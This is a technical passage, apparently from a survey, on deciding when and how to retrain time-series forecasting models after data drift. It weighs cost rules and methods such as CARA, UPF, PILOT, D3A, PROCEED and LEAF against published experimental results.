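Some changes in the data are harmless. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, retraining the firm's price model gains almost nothing. Similarly, in one of their classification experiments, most of the data moved around, but the cases that needed a prediction stayed in one region and the rule for classifying them never changed. A model that was never retrained got nearly all of them right. When the ADWIN detector triggered about 32 retrainings, accuracy averaged only 93%, probably because each new model learned from just the latest batch, which often came from a different region.

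Other changes, such as the Christmas peak that set off alarms when it began, end before a new model can improve forecasts enough to justify building it. Refitting during a temporary change can even make forecasts worse, because the new parameters are wrong once the old process returns.

Some changes can also be beyond what any available model can learn, such as a doubling of the noise. In the supply-chain tests of *DriftGuard*, severe drift raised the weighted percentage error from 0.048 to 0.217, and retraining reduced it only to 0.098, about twice the original error. Sometimes the data needed for a good refit don't exist yet. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, point out that an alarm doesn't show how many new observations a stable refit requires.

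### The cost rule

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, propose treating each update of a model as an investment. The gain is the old model's loss minus the new model's loss, summed over every forecast until the next update. The cost includes computing, data transfer, forecasts that arrive late because the system is busy, and the price of obtaining true values, which in a chemical plant may take laboratory work. An update is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost. When the saving per forecast is roughly constant, the rule becomes

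g · n > K

where g is the expected saving per forecast, n is the number of forecasts still to come before the process changes again, and K is the cost of retraining in the same units as g.

In the example series, the rise in c doubles the frozen model's one-step MSE from 1 to 2. The alarm comes about ten steps later. If the refit estimates the new c from those ten errors, the uncertainty in the estimate adds about 0.1 to the MSE, so the new model's MSE is about 1.1, which is 0.9 lower than the frozen model's. Suppose retraining is worthwhile only if it reduces total squared error by more than 180. The new regime must then last more than 180/0.9 = 200 further steps, which is just over eight days for an hourly series and more than six months for a daily one.

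We can't know n in advance, but we can estimate it roughly from past changes. With a hazard of 1/250, as in the Bayesian example, the expected saving is 250 × 0.9 = 225, which is more than retraining costs. The regime has only a 45% chance of lasting the 200 steps needed to recover that cost, so retraining loses money slightly more often than not. It is still worthwhile on average because the savings when a regime lasts long outweigh the more frequent losses.

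If the shift reverses, the refitted model will have the wrong c, and its MSE will be 1.1 higher than the old model's at every step until someone restores the old version.

The rule also has to allow for false alarms. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, an article for forecasting practitioners, Katz (2026) contrasts the question behind a control chart, "Is this surprising?", with the question "Is acting worth it?" He recommends retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of a needless retraining divided by the cost of leaving a shifted model alone. His example figures are $1,000 for a retraining and $500 a day for stale forecasts. If a shifted model would otherwise stay stale for ten days, leaving it alone would cost $5,000, so retraining is justified when the probability of a shift exceeds 20%.

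The decision to retrain must account for the damage a needless retraining can do to the model, which can be large. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.5 climbs from zero past 5 in ten steps only if the errors average more than 1, whether or not anything has changed. After a false alarm, a refit on those ten errors alone would raise c by about 1 and double the MSE. If 80% of alarms are real, the expected saving per step falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, and the regime must last almost 350 steps to justify the refit. If barely half of them are real, such a refit isn't justified however long the regime lasts.

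Žliobaitė and colleagues tested their framework on hourly data from a chemical reactor, where a regression model estimates the activity of a decaying catalyst. They tried update intervals of up to 240 hours. Updating every hour gave the lowest error, but updating every 54 hours gave the highest gain per unit of computing. That ratio is a questionable guide to how often to update. If gain and computing are measured in the same unit, an update that gains 100 and uses 10 has a better ratio than one that gains 300 and uses 50, but its net gain is only 90, compared with 250 for the other.

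### Testing the saving before paying for it

The saving g can be estimated from data. Katz suggests running a shadow model, which is a lightweight model fitted to recent data whose forecasts nobody uses, and comparing its errors with those of the model in service. If the shadow model is clearly better, the process has changed. If both do badly, the cause may be a fault in the inputs or the data pipeline.

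In the example series, the shadow can be the frozen model with its one-step forecasts raised by 1. If the frozen model's error is e, the shadow's is e − 1, and the difference between their squared errors is

e² − (e − 1)² = 2e − 1

This averages +1 if c has really risen and −1 if the alarm was false, with a standard deviation of 2 either way. After 16 forecasts, the standard error of the average is 0.5, so the two cases are four standard errors apart. Delaying a justified retraining by 16 steps adds about 14 units of loss, compared with 180 for retraining. The test also works when only the noise has doubled, because the shadow then does worse than the frozen model. The errors are noisier in that case, so the test needs about four times as many forecasts for an equally clear result.

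The same comparison works after a retraining. Žliobaitė and colleagues keep the previous model running until the next update, which shows how much each update helped. Running an old model usually takes far less computation than training a new one.

### CARA: staleness against retraining cost

CARA, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm, is the method that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis developed for this decision and published in a journal in 2024. It estimates how much the old model's age is costing on the cases that now need a prediction, and works as follows:

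1. Take the newest batch of data with known outcomes and compute the current model's loss on each item.
2. For each new case, average these losses, giving more weight to items that resemble the case. Add up the results over all new cases.
3. Repeat the calculation with the batch on which the model was trained, and subtract. The difference is the staleness cost. Without the subtraction, cases that were always hard to predict would look like drift.
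4. Express the cost of retraining in the same units. If one second of computing is worth 30 wrong predictions, a five-second training run costs 150.
5. On stored data, try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total of staleness and retraining costs.
6. From then on, retrain whenever the staleness cost reaches that threshold.

For a forecaster, the cases would be the current lookback windows, and errors made after similar windows would count most.

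The best threshold is often well below the cost of one retraining. In the example series, staleness is about 1 per step and never comes near the retraining cost of 180, so a rule that compared the two directly would never retrain, however long the regime lasted. Choosing the threshold on stored data avoids this mistake if future regimes last about as long as past ones.

A second version of CARA adds up staleness since the last retraining and retrains when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 180, it would retrain after 180 steps in the example. Waiting this long limits the damage. If the regime ends sooner, the rule has rightly avoided a retraining. If the regime lasts longer, the total is at most 360 units, twice the total with perfect foresight, assuming the new model removes all the staleness. A third version looks for the best fixed retraining interval.

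The experiments covered three synthetic and three real classification problems, with a range of retraining costs. The table shows the results for the New South Wales electricity price data used in the original DDM experiments. The first column gives the percentage by which each policy's total cost exceeded the lowest possible cost, calculated in hindsight.

| Policy | Excess cost | Retrainings | Accuracy |
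|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold version | 8% | 2.4 | 68% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 0 | 64% |
| DDM | 157% | 11.6 | 73% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 20.0 | 72% |

Following the two detectors gave more accurate predictions than CARA but required many more retrainings, and ignoring them would have cost much less over this range of costs. On flight delays, however, never retraining had an excess cost of 141%, against 86% for ADWIN.

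The comparison favours CARA in one respect, because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis computed the total cost with CARA's own staleness formula. CARA minimises that formula on the stored data, and the detectors do not use it.

### UPF: forecasting the accuracy of models that don't exist yet

CARA measures staleness now. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, instead forecast how accurate the old model and possible new ones will be. Over a period of T steps, they minimise

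α · (number of retrainings) + Σ (error rate of the model in use at each step)

where α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of errors. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster or UPF, has five steps:

1. Train a model at each of several past dates and record its error rate on every later batch.
2. Fit a small regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the date of use, the model's age and a summary of how far the data have shifted.
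3. Use the regression to predict error rates for the current model and for models trained now or later, each with a range of uncertainty.
4. Add up the predicted costs to the end of the period, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model. Both totals allow for later retrainings under the same rule.
5. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two totals, and retrain only if the one for retraining is lower.

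The last step makes UPF conservative. Suppose keeping the model has an expected cost of 300 with a standard deviation of 20, and retraining has an expected cost of 290 with a standard deviation of 60. Retraining has the lower expected cost, but its 95th percentile is about 389, against 333 for keeping the model, so UPF keeps it.

UPF had the lowest cost, averaged over values of α, on six of seven classification datasets, and CARA narrowly won on the seventh. Some of the leads were tiny. On the electricity data, UPF retrained more often when the retraining cost was lower. With a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), it retrained 0.1 times per run on average, and its total cost was 2.69, almost equal to the 2.68 possible with hindsight. With a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), it retrained 2.5 times and its total cost was 2.24, while the best schedule would have retrained 5.6 times for a total of 1.93.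 ADWIN retrained once on average in both settings because its threshold does not depend on the retraining cost.

Regol and colleagues also derive a quick check on whether retraining is worth considering. If two models trained one step apart never differ by more than L in expected loss, the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With α = 180 and L = 0.9, this rules out retraining for any period of up to 15 steps. That limit is far below the 200 steps that the example requires, because the check allows for a process that shifts again at every step.

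### RCCDA: a threshold that rises with spending

Some systems have a fixed budget for retraining instead of a price per retraining. RCCDA (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) updates the model when the estimated gain exceeds a threshold that depends on how much of the budget past updates have used. If each update uses 1 unit and the budget is 0.1 units per step, the threshold starts at 0.4, rises to 1.3 after an update, and takes nine steps without updates to return to 0.4.

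The experiments limited updates to 10% of steps on two image classification tasks, each with four patterns of drift. RCCDA had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations. It beat periodic updates by up to 18 percentage points when drift came in random spikes, but in one case of slower drift it beat a plain threshold on the loss by only 0.3 points. The estimated gain in these tests actually measures how far the loss has risen, so extra noise could use up the update budget without improving the model.

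### PILOT: predicting a rise in forecast error

PILOT, the system by Kwak and colleagues that monitors completed 96-step forecasts, is the only one of these methods whose developers tested it on forecasting. It has no term for the cost of retraining, and works as follows:

1. Train the forecaster, freeze it, and record its errors on a later stretch of data.
2. Label each moment in that stretch with the average squared error over the following 48 hours minus the average over the preceding 48.
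3. Train a small neural network, the scorer, to predict this label from errors already known at that moment.
4. In live use, compare each new score with the running mean and standard deviation of all scores so far. Retrain if it is more than one standard deviation above the mean and at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining.

Each retraining starts from the old parameters and uses the latest 1,000 observations.

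The label can be computed without retraining a model hundreds of times, but it doesn't measure the benefit of retraining. Suppose a frozen model's squared error doubles from 1 to 2 and stays there. The label is 1 at the jump and returns to zero 48 hours later, even though retraining would still halve the error. The label also becomes positive when noise rises, which retraining can't reduce.

### How PILOT compared with six other policies

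Kwak and colleagues used eight standard datasets, four of electricity transformer measurements and one each of electricity use, exchange rates, road traffic and weather. They tested three forecasters, with three random seeds for each: DLinear (a linear model), iTransformer (a transformer) and TimesNet (a convolutional network). All seven policies started from the same trained forecaster and retrained it in the same way, so they differed only in when they retrained it.

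In the table, the average rank runs from 1 (lowest MSE) to 7 (highest). Trigger precision is the share of retrainings that came shortly before the error of a never-retrained model rose. The episode hit rate is the share of periods of rising error that contained at least one retraining.

| Policy | Rank, DLinear | Rank, iTransformer | Rank, TimesNet | Trigger precision | Episode hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
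| No retraining | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 | – | – |
| Periodic | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 0.482 | 0.417 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 | 0.518 | 0.243 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 | 0.514 | 0.574 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 | 0.588 | 0.233 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 | 0.437 | 0.353 |
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 | 0.707 | 0.468 |

PILOT had the best average rank with every forecaster. Its MSE was significantly lower in 14 of 18 comparisons with other policies. The four exceptions all involved TimesNet, where PILOT's lead over periodic retraining could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The significant results also warrant some caution, because each test treated three runs on the same dataset as independent.

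The differences behind these ranks are also small. Averaged over the eight datasets, PILOT's MSE was 0.2% lower than that of periodic retraining with DLinear, 1.4% lower with iTransformer and 0.3% higher with TimesNet. Periodic retraining reduced the average MSE of these three models by 3%, 4% and 13%, respectively, compared with no retraining, so retraining at all mattered much more than timing it well. PILOT did need about 14% fewer retrainings than the periodic schedule. On one transformer dataset, it cut TimesNet's total retraining time from 102 seconds to 49, with 0.5% higher error. Savings this small matter only if each retraining also requires other resources, such as staff time to check the new model.

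A periodic schedule that ignores errors has a precision of 0.482, so ADWIN's 0.518 is only slightly better. PILOT's 0.707 is much higher, but its scorer was trained to predict the same thing that precision measures, and the figure does not show that the retrainings helped.

To separate the effect of timing from that of frequency, Kwak and colleagues retrained DLinear as many times as under PILOT, but at even intervals. The table gives the MSE on each dataset.

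| Dataset | No retraining | Evenly spaced | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hourly, first | 0.4572 | 0.5619 | 0.4501 |
| Transformer, hourly, second | 0.2343 | 0.2395 | 0.2185 |
| Transformer, 15-minute, first | 0.3651 | 0.3576 | 0.3606 |
| Transformer, 15-minute, second | 0.1756 | 0.1782 | 0.1598 |
| Electricity use | 0.1963 | 0.2041 | 0.1962 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0888 | 0.0879 | 0.0776 |
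| Weather | 0.1911 | 0.1853 | 0.1819 |
| Traffic | 0.6546 | 0.6416 | 0.6410 |

Evenly spaced retraining did worse than no retraining on four of the eight datasets, and PILOT beat it on seven. These results are weaker evidence that timing matters than they appear, because they are hard to reconcile with the main experiment. The periodic policy there also retrained at even intervals, 16 times on the first dataset, with an MSE of 0.4514. About 17 evenly spaced retrainings should not produce an error 24% higher on the same dataset, as they did in this comparison. Kwak and colleagues do not explain the gap, and until someone does, the main experiment is the better guide to how much timing matters.

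Exchange rates with iTransformer are the clearest case against PILOT:

| Policy | Retrainings | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0.0939 |
| UPF | 1.0 | 0.0939 |
| ADWIN | 2.0 | 0.0923 |
| Periodic | 7.0 | 0.1000 |
| CARA | 8.3 | 0.1039 |
| KSWIN | 13.0 | 0.1085 |
| PILOT | 20.7 | 0.1125 |

Beyond two retrainings, every policy that retrained more had a higher error. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, so each refit on 1,000 recent values may have fitted the model to noise. On the same data, however, PILOT's 23 retrainings reduced DLinear's MSE from 0.0888 to 0.0776. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the series, so an alarm based on the data alone cannot show whether retraining will help.

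Two further experiments cast doubt on using a coming rise in error as the signal for retraining. In one, Kwak and colleagues replaced the scorer's prediction with the true label, which isn't available in live use because it depends on future errors. TimesNet did worse with the true label on seven of the eight datasets. Kwak and colleagues suggest that the scorer filters out noise in the label. Knowing exactly when errors will rise may also be of limited use in deciding when to retrain. However, the two versions may have retrained different numbers of times, which could also have affected the results.

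The other experiment trained the scorer on the measured benefit of retraining, which is closer to what the cost rule requires. The average MSE was slightly lower with TimesNet and slightly higher with the other two forecasters. The benefit of a single retraining is probably hard to predict from past errors alone.

This ranking does not fully test CARA and UPF because it counts only errors, while both methods minimise the total cost of errors and retraining. Kwak and colleagues also fixed CARA's threshold at 0.05, although the method's main idea is to choose that threshold to suit the costs.

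### Cost estimates against well-tuned alarms

Estimating costs does not guarantee better retraining decisions than using a simple detector. In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz (2026) simulated a regression model over 200 periods under 72 combinations of drift type, drift frequency and retraining cost. He tuned every policy on separate simulated data. Two policies estimated the expected loss from waiting and retrained when it exceeded the cost of retraining. One had a lower total cost than a cumulative-sum detector in 6 of the 72 combinations, and the other in 2. On average, their total costs were about 15% higher than the detector's.

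A likely reason is that these policies compared the full cost of retraining with the loss over only one more period, which is the same as setting n = 1 in the cost rule. A simpler policy avoided this by applying a tuned threshold to the gap between the frozen model and a copy that kept learning. It beat the cumulative sum in 58 combinations, but by only 2.5% on average.

Tuning matters for detectors too. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), a study of classification, found that over-sensitive detectors used more energy than scheduled retraining and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy, while a detector that never raised an alarm used energy without any benefit. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecast the processor and memory use of servers, retraining after alarms was more accurate than monthly retraining on three machines. On another machine, retraining after alarms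 was about as accurate as never retraining, and monthly retraining was usually much more accurate.

A fixed schedule keeps retraining even when nothing changes. In Katz's simulations without any shift, the tuned schedule retrained about 47 times in 200 periods, and its total cost was more than three times that of never retraining. The tuned cumulative sum retrained eight times and had a lower total cost than either.

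## Retraining or updating the forecaster

Once a refit seems worthwhile, the operator must choose which data to use. Data from before the change bias the new parameters because the process that generated them no longer exists. Using only later data avoids this bias, but at first there are so few points that the new parameters mostly fit noise.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) showed in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* that using only the data from after a change isn't always best. Older data add bias, but they also make the estimates less noisy, and after a small change the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

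In the example series, we can re-estimate c by adding the average of the frozen model's recent one-step errors to its old value. Suppose the average covers n₁ errors from after the change and n₀ from before it, and c has risen by δ. The old errors average zero, so they pull the estimate back towards the old value. The new one-step MSE is

1 + δ² · (n₀ / (n₀ + n₁))² + 1 / (n₀ + n₁)

The middle term is the squared bias, and the last term is the noise left in the estimate. The table gives the MSE ten steps after the change.

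| Data used | c rises by 1 | c rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| 10 new errors | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 new and 12 old errors | 1.34 | 1.07 |

After the small rise, refitting on new data alone does slightly worse than not refitting, and refitting on a mixture of old and new data does better than either. The best number of old errors to include is n₁ / (2δ²n₁ − 1), or all of them if the denominator is zero or negative. For a rise of 1, the formula gives half an error, so the old data are almost useless.

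Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regression models. Old data are more useful when the break is small, when there are few new observations, and when the noise was weaker before the break. They assume that the inputs are unrelated to past noise, which is false for any model that uses past values of the series. For such models, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the best window also depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

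The formula requires the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate. In one set of simulations with 100 observations and a small break after the 25th, the estimated break date averaged observation 16. Pesaran and Timmermann found that choosing the window by formula generally gave slightly higher errors than using all the data after the estimated break. They also tried two methods that can work without a break date. Cross-validation holds back the latest quarter of the data, tries many starting dates and keeps the one with the lowest error. Pooling fits the same model on windows of every length and averages the forecasts.

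No method was best in every case. For large breaks in the coefficients, estimating the break date first usually helped. Pooling did well for small breaks, which are the hardest to date. When only the noise changed, using the full history was generally best.

### How soon a refit can help

If we refit p parameters on n points from after the change, the one-step MSE in the example series is about 1 + p/n. Refitting c alone gives an MSE of about 1.1 after ten points. A forecaster with ten parameters, say a constant and weights on the last nine values, has an MSE of about 2 after the same ten points, and only then becomes about as accurate as the frozen model.

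Even this is optimistic, because the approximation holds only when n is much larger than p. With ten points and ten parameters, the fitted model passes through every point, noise included. For independent, normally distributed inputs, a more accurate expression is 1 + p/(n − p − 1).

| Points since the change | 1 + p/n | 1 + p/(n − p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.83 | 11.00 |
| 15 | 1.67 | 3.50 |
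| 21 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

By this estimate, a model refit after 15 points would have nearly twice the error of the frozen model, and it would take about 21 points to match it. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend using at least two to three times as many observations as parameters, which would be 20 to 30 observations here.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training points, yet they can still work well when trained with early stopping or penalties on large weights. The number of parameters therefore overstates how much data they need, but there is no equally simple formula to use instead.

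### A test of whether enough data have arrived

In March 2026, Fujiwara and colleagues proposed a test called CALIPER, which estimates from the data alone when a refit is likely to be stable. It relies on the idea that in a predictable system, similar situations lead to similar next values. After a drift detector raises an alarm, CALIPER repeats these steps for each new observation:

1. Pair every observation since the alarm with the one that followed it.
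2. Take the newest pair and give each earlier pair a weight of exp(−θr), where r is the distance between the two starting situations, divided by the average distance. With θ = 0 all pairs count equally. A larger θ concentrates the weight on similar situations.
3. Compute the effective number of pairs, (Σw)² / Σw², for the largest θ. If it is below a minimum that grows with the number of variables, wait for more data.
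4. For each of several values of θ, fit a weighted linear regression, predict the newest value and add the error to a running total for that θ.
5. Retrain as soon as the totals never increase from one θ to the next larger one.

Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on human motion, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems, using ADWIN or KSWIN to detect drift. They compared it with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 points. The best fixed size varied a lot. For a small neural network, 512 points gave the lowest error of the three sizes on the chemical plant and the highest on human motion. CALIPER usually performed close to the best fixed size without any tuning for the dataset.

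CALIPER would probably work badly on the example series, because a single straight line describes every situation. The regression with equal weights therefore makes the best use of the data, and concentrating on similar situations only adds noise. The totals would tend to rise with θ, and the test would pass only by luck. CALIPER suits systems in which the relation between one value and the next differs from situation to situation. Its result also doesn't depend on the forecaster, so it is the same for a model with two parameters as for one with a million.

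### From scratch, from the old parameters, or in small steps

A refit from scratch discards the old parameters. A warm start continues training from them on the chosen data. An incremental update adjusts the parameters slightly after each new observation, without reusing earlier ones.

Incremental updates are easy to analyse in the example series. After each forecast, we move c by a fraction η of the latest error:

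c ← c + η · e(t)

The fraction η is the learning rate. Each update removes a fraction η of the remaining error in c but also adds a fraction η of the latest noise.

| Learning rate | Steps to halve the mistake in c | Permanent addition to the MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

The last column applies even if nothing ever changes. *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dilemma for neural networks. A high learning rate makes the model follow noise, and a low one makes it adapt too slowly after a large change.

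Incremental updates can also produce very large errors. In the CALIPER experiments, a small neural network that learned one step at a time had an MSE of 412.6 on human motion, compared with 7.1 when CALIPER timed its retraining. The training was probably unstable, so this result is poor evidence against incremental updates in general. With a transformer on the car data, incremental updates did slightly better than retraining (1.87 against 1.95).

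A warm start that stops early can give a lower error than either the frozen model or a full refit. With the same small rise of 0.3 and ten new errors, moving c about halfway from its old value to the new estimate gives an MSE of 1.05, compared with 1.09 for the frozen model, 1.10 for the refit on new data and 1.07 for the best mixture of old and new errors. The old c is so useful here because it summarises a long history. After a rise of 1, however, stopping halfway gives an MSE of about 1.3, while a full refit on the same ten errors gives 1.1.

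### Forgetting earlier patterns

Updating a model on recent data can worsen its forecasts of patterns that those data don't contain. Suppose a shop updates its sales forecaster using only data from January to March. A model refitted from scratch on those months can't learn the Christmas peak. A warm start preserves the peak in a linear model with a separate Christmas coefficient, because the new data don't affect that coefficient. A neural network uses the same parameters for many patterns, so adjusting them to fit January to March also changes its forecasts for December. Machine learning researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

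The common remedy is replay, which mixes stored older examples into each update. Storing whole models for patterns that recur is another.

*Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several choices of training data on six electricity datasets. The table gives the MSE of PatchTST, a transformer. The frozen version was trained on the first 70% of each dataset. The other versions had their last few layers updated at regular intervals, every 12 days for the hourly data.

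| Data | Frozen | All data so far | Newest period only | Newest period with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric load, first area | 0.744 | 0.661 | 0.961 | 0.866 |
| Electric load, second area | 0.672 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.781 |
| Electric load, third area | 1.892 | 1.800 | 2.734 | 2.315 |
| Transformer, hourly | 0.725 | 0.721 | 0.689 | 0.690 |
| Transformer, 15-minute | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.887 | 0.809 |
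| Electricity use | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 0.120 |

On five of the six datasets, updating on the newest period alone was worse than leaving the model frozen, and replay recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Likely reasons include forgetting and the noise in such a short stretch of data. On the hourly transformer data, updating on the newest period alone worked best, so the older data probably did more harm than good. Learning from all the data was the safest policy, although it improved on the frozen model by less than 1% in three cases.

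### Switching between updates and retraining

Baier and colleagues combined updating and retraining in their 2020 study of New York taxi demand. Their "switching scheme" chooses between the two for a single forecaster and never switches to a different forecaster. If an alarm comes within a year of the last full training, the scheme updates the existing model on the latest two years of data. If the alarm comes later, it retrains the model from scratch on the latest two years. Updating lets the model build on what it has already learned, while occasional retraining removes relations that no longer hold.

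The forecaster was XGBoost, a boosted-tree model first trained on data from 2009 and 2010. It then forecast demand one hour ahead in the 20 busiest zones until June 2018. STEPD, in the last row, is a drift detector that compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy.

| Policy | sMAPE (%) | RMSE | Updates | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 11.354 | 57.568 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining every quarter | 10.996 | 55.906 | 0 | 30 |
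| Updates every quarter | 10.913 | 54.430 | 30 | 0 |
| ADWIN with retraining | 11.036 | 56.013 | 0 | 36 |
| ADWIN with updates | 10.946 | 54.447 | 28 | 0 |
| ADWIN with switching | 10.726 | 54.582 | 27 | 6 |
| STEPD with switching | 10.864 | 55.218 | 11 | 5 |

Relative to the static model, the scheme with ADWIN reduced sMAPE by 5.5% and quarterly updates reduced it by 3.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. With STEPD, the scheme still had a lower sMAPE than quarterly updates and used about half as many interventions.

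The ranking depends on the error measure, however, and quarterly updates had the lowest RMSE. RMSE rises and falls with demand, which hid the static model's decay after 2014. A 12% miss on 200 rides is an error of 24 rides, smaller than the 40-ride error from a 10% miss on 400. RMSE also gives most weight to the busy early years, when quarterly updates did best. After 2014 the quarterly updates deteriorated and became the weakest of the leading policies, and from 2016 even quarterly retraining did better. Baier and colleagues conclude that XGBoost can't be updated indefinitely and eventually needs a reset.

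They didn't show that a year is the right limit, and they recommend choosing the limit based on knowledge of the application. The advantage also disappeared in a second test, where the task was to classify flights from Chicago as delayed or on time. With ADWIN, switching was 74.9% accurate and plain retraining was 75.0% accurate.

### FSNet and D3A

Neural forecasters have so many parameters that researchers have built special methods to update them quickly. FSNet (2023) adds a small adapter to each layer of a convolutional network. In ordinary training, the gradient shows how to change each parameter to reduce the latest error. FSNet keeps a running average of each layer's gradients, and the adapter uses this average to adjust the layer directly. FSNet also stores past adjustments in a memory. When the newest gradients point sharply away from their longer-run average, it retrieves an adjustment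 that suited a similar situation.

FSNet's original tests used true values before they would have been available in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested it with both immediate and realistically delayed feedback on six datasets, at horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps. With immediate feedback, FSNet's average MSE was 1.18, compared with 1.83 for the same kind of network with ordinary incremental updates. With realistic delays, the averages rose to 3.79 for FSNet and 3.48 for the ordinary network. FSNet still had lower error in nine of the twelve comparisons at the longer horizons, but its error was so much higher in the other three that its average was worse.

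Their own method, D3A, makes small updates all the time and a thorough one when the errors rise:

1. Store the loss of every forecast since the last thorough update.
2. Compare the average of the latest 16 losses with the average of all of them.
3. If the recent average is significantly higher, or a fixed number of steps has passed, train the whole model on the recent data together with a larger set of older data.
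4. Add random noise to the inputs of the older data, with the same variance as the inputs themselves.

The noise is meant to reduce forgetting without tying the model to outdated relations. It weakens the correlations in the old data, so the model relies on them less. This helps if those correlations no longer hold but can hurt if they do. In the example series, a model that learned only from noisy old data would estimate the coefficient as 0.4, although it stayed at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by giving the old data a low weight when a dataset has few variables.

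With delayed feedback, D3A cut the average MSE of the ordinary network by 32% and that of FSNet by 33%. Much of this improvement may come from frequent, thorough training more than from good timing, because the detector often triggers when the losses are stable. It divides the difference in step 2 by the standard error of an average over all the stored losses, although the recent average covers only 16. After 100 stable, independent losses, the score therefore exceeds a threshold of 2 at about one step in five.

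### PROCEED and its successors

A model that learns only from complete forecasts is always at least one horizon behind. PROCEED, by Zhao and Shen, tries to close this gap by using the newest inputs, which are available at once:

1. Update the model on the newest complete forecast, issued H steps ago.
2. Let one small network summarise that older example as a list of numbers, and another summarise the current lookback window.
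3. Subtract the first summary from the second to get an estimate of the drift in between.
4. Let a third network turn this estimate into scaling factors for the model's parameters.
5. Forecast with the scaled parameters, then discard the scaling.

To keep the third network small, PROCEED generates one factor for each row and one for each column of a layer's parameters, then multiplies each parameter by its row and column factors. A 512 by 512 layer then needs 1,024 factors instead of 262,144. PROCEED trains the three networks on shuffled historical examples, which provides many artificial drifts for training.

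On five datasets, PROCEED reduced the average error by 10.3% for PatchTST and 12.9% for iTransformer, compared with frozen models. The scaling accounts for only part of this reduction, since ordinary updates alone gave an MSE 4.9% higher than PROCEED's for PatchTST and 7.3% higher for iTransformer.

For an older convolutional network, the reduction was 42.3%, but much of that came from the network's poor accuracy before adaptation. In forecasting electricity use 24 steps ahead, PROCEED cut the network's MSE from 57.8 to 5.9. A frozen PatchTST had an MSE of 4.2 on the same task, so replacing the forecaster would have helped more than adapting it.

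*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how PROCEED estimates drift. PROCEED condenses each example into one summary before comparing them, so changes in different parts of the data can get lost. Unmix Drift expresses each example as shares of several learned components and compares them component by component. Because the shares add up to one, rises and falls offset each other, and a plain average of the differences would be close to zero. The method therefore gives more weight to the components that changed most. It had a lower MSE than PROCEED in 44 of 45 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, with similar computing time and memory.

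Two other methods, DSOF and Act-Now, also avoid waiting for the whole horizon. Act-Now learns from the true values that have already arrived and fills the gaps with estimates, while a separate process learns from complete forecasts. DSOF similarly splits learning into a fast and a slow process.

### LEAF: lasting and short-lived drift

LEAF, developed by Chen and colleagues, treats lasting and short-lived drift separately. For lasting drift, it predicts the model's parameters for the next period. Suppose the best value of a coefficient was 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in the last three periods. Refitting on the latest period would give 1.2, which will be too low for the next period if the trend continues, while extrapolation gives 1.3. LEAF extrapolates a compressed code for the parameters of the model's last few layers. A small network predicts the next code from the previous ones, and another network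 converts it into parameters.

For short-lived drift, such as the effect of a holiday, LEAF adjusts the code separately for each forecast. Because the true values aren't known yet, it replaces the forecast error with a learned substitute that accounts for how the current inputs differ from the recent training data.

Extrapolation can overshoot after a sudden change. If c has been 2, 2 and 3, continuing the latest movement gives 4, when the right answer is 3. LEAF can learn from past data to extrapolate less, but only if those data contain similar jumps.

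On average, LEAF's error was 14.4% lower than the second-best method's, but the gain depended heavily on the forecaster. The MSE fell by 35.4% with an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. With PatchTST, LEAF beat simple updates on all the data so far for only two of the six datasets. It tied on one and lost on the other three, where even the frozen model had a lower MSE than LEAF.

Most of these comparisons also overstate the benefit of adaptation because the frozen models were trained on so little data. Zhao and Shen trained theirs on the first 20% of each dataset and tested them on the last 75%. For a two-year series, that is less than five months of training data, which doesn't cover a full year. In Chen and colleagues' results on the first electric load series, PatchTST had an MSE of 2.23 when frozen after 10% of the data and 0.74 when frozen after 70%. So some of the improvement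 these studies attribute to following drift must come from having more data. Zanotti's retail models, which learned from thousands of series before he froze them, had much less to gain.

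## Switching to another model

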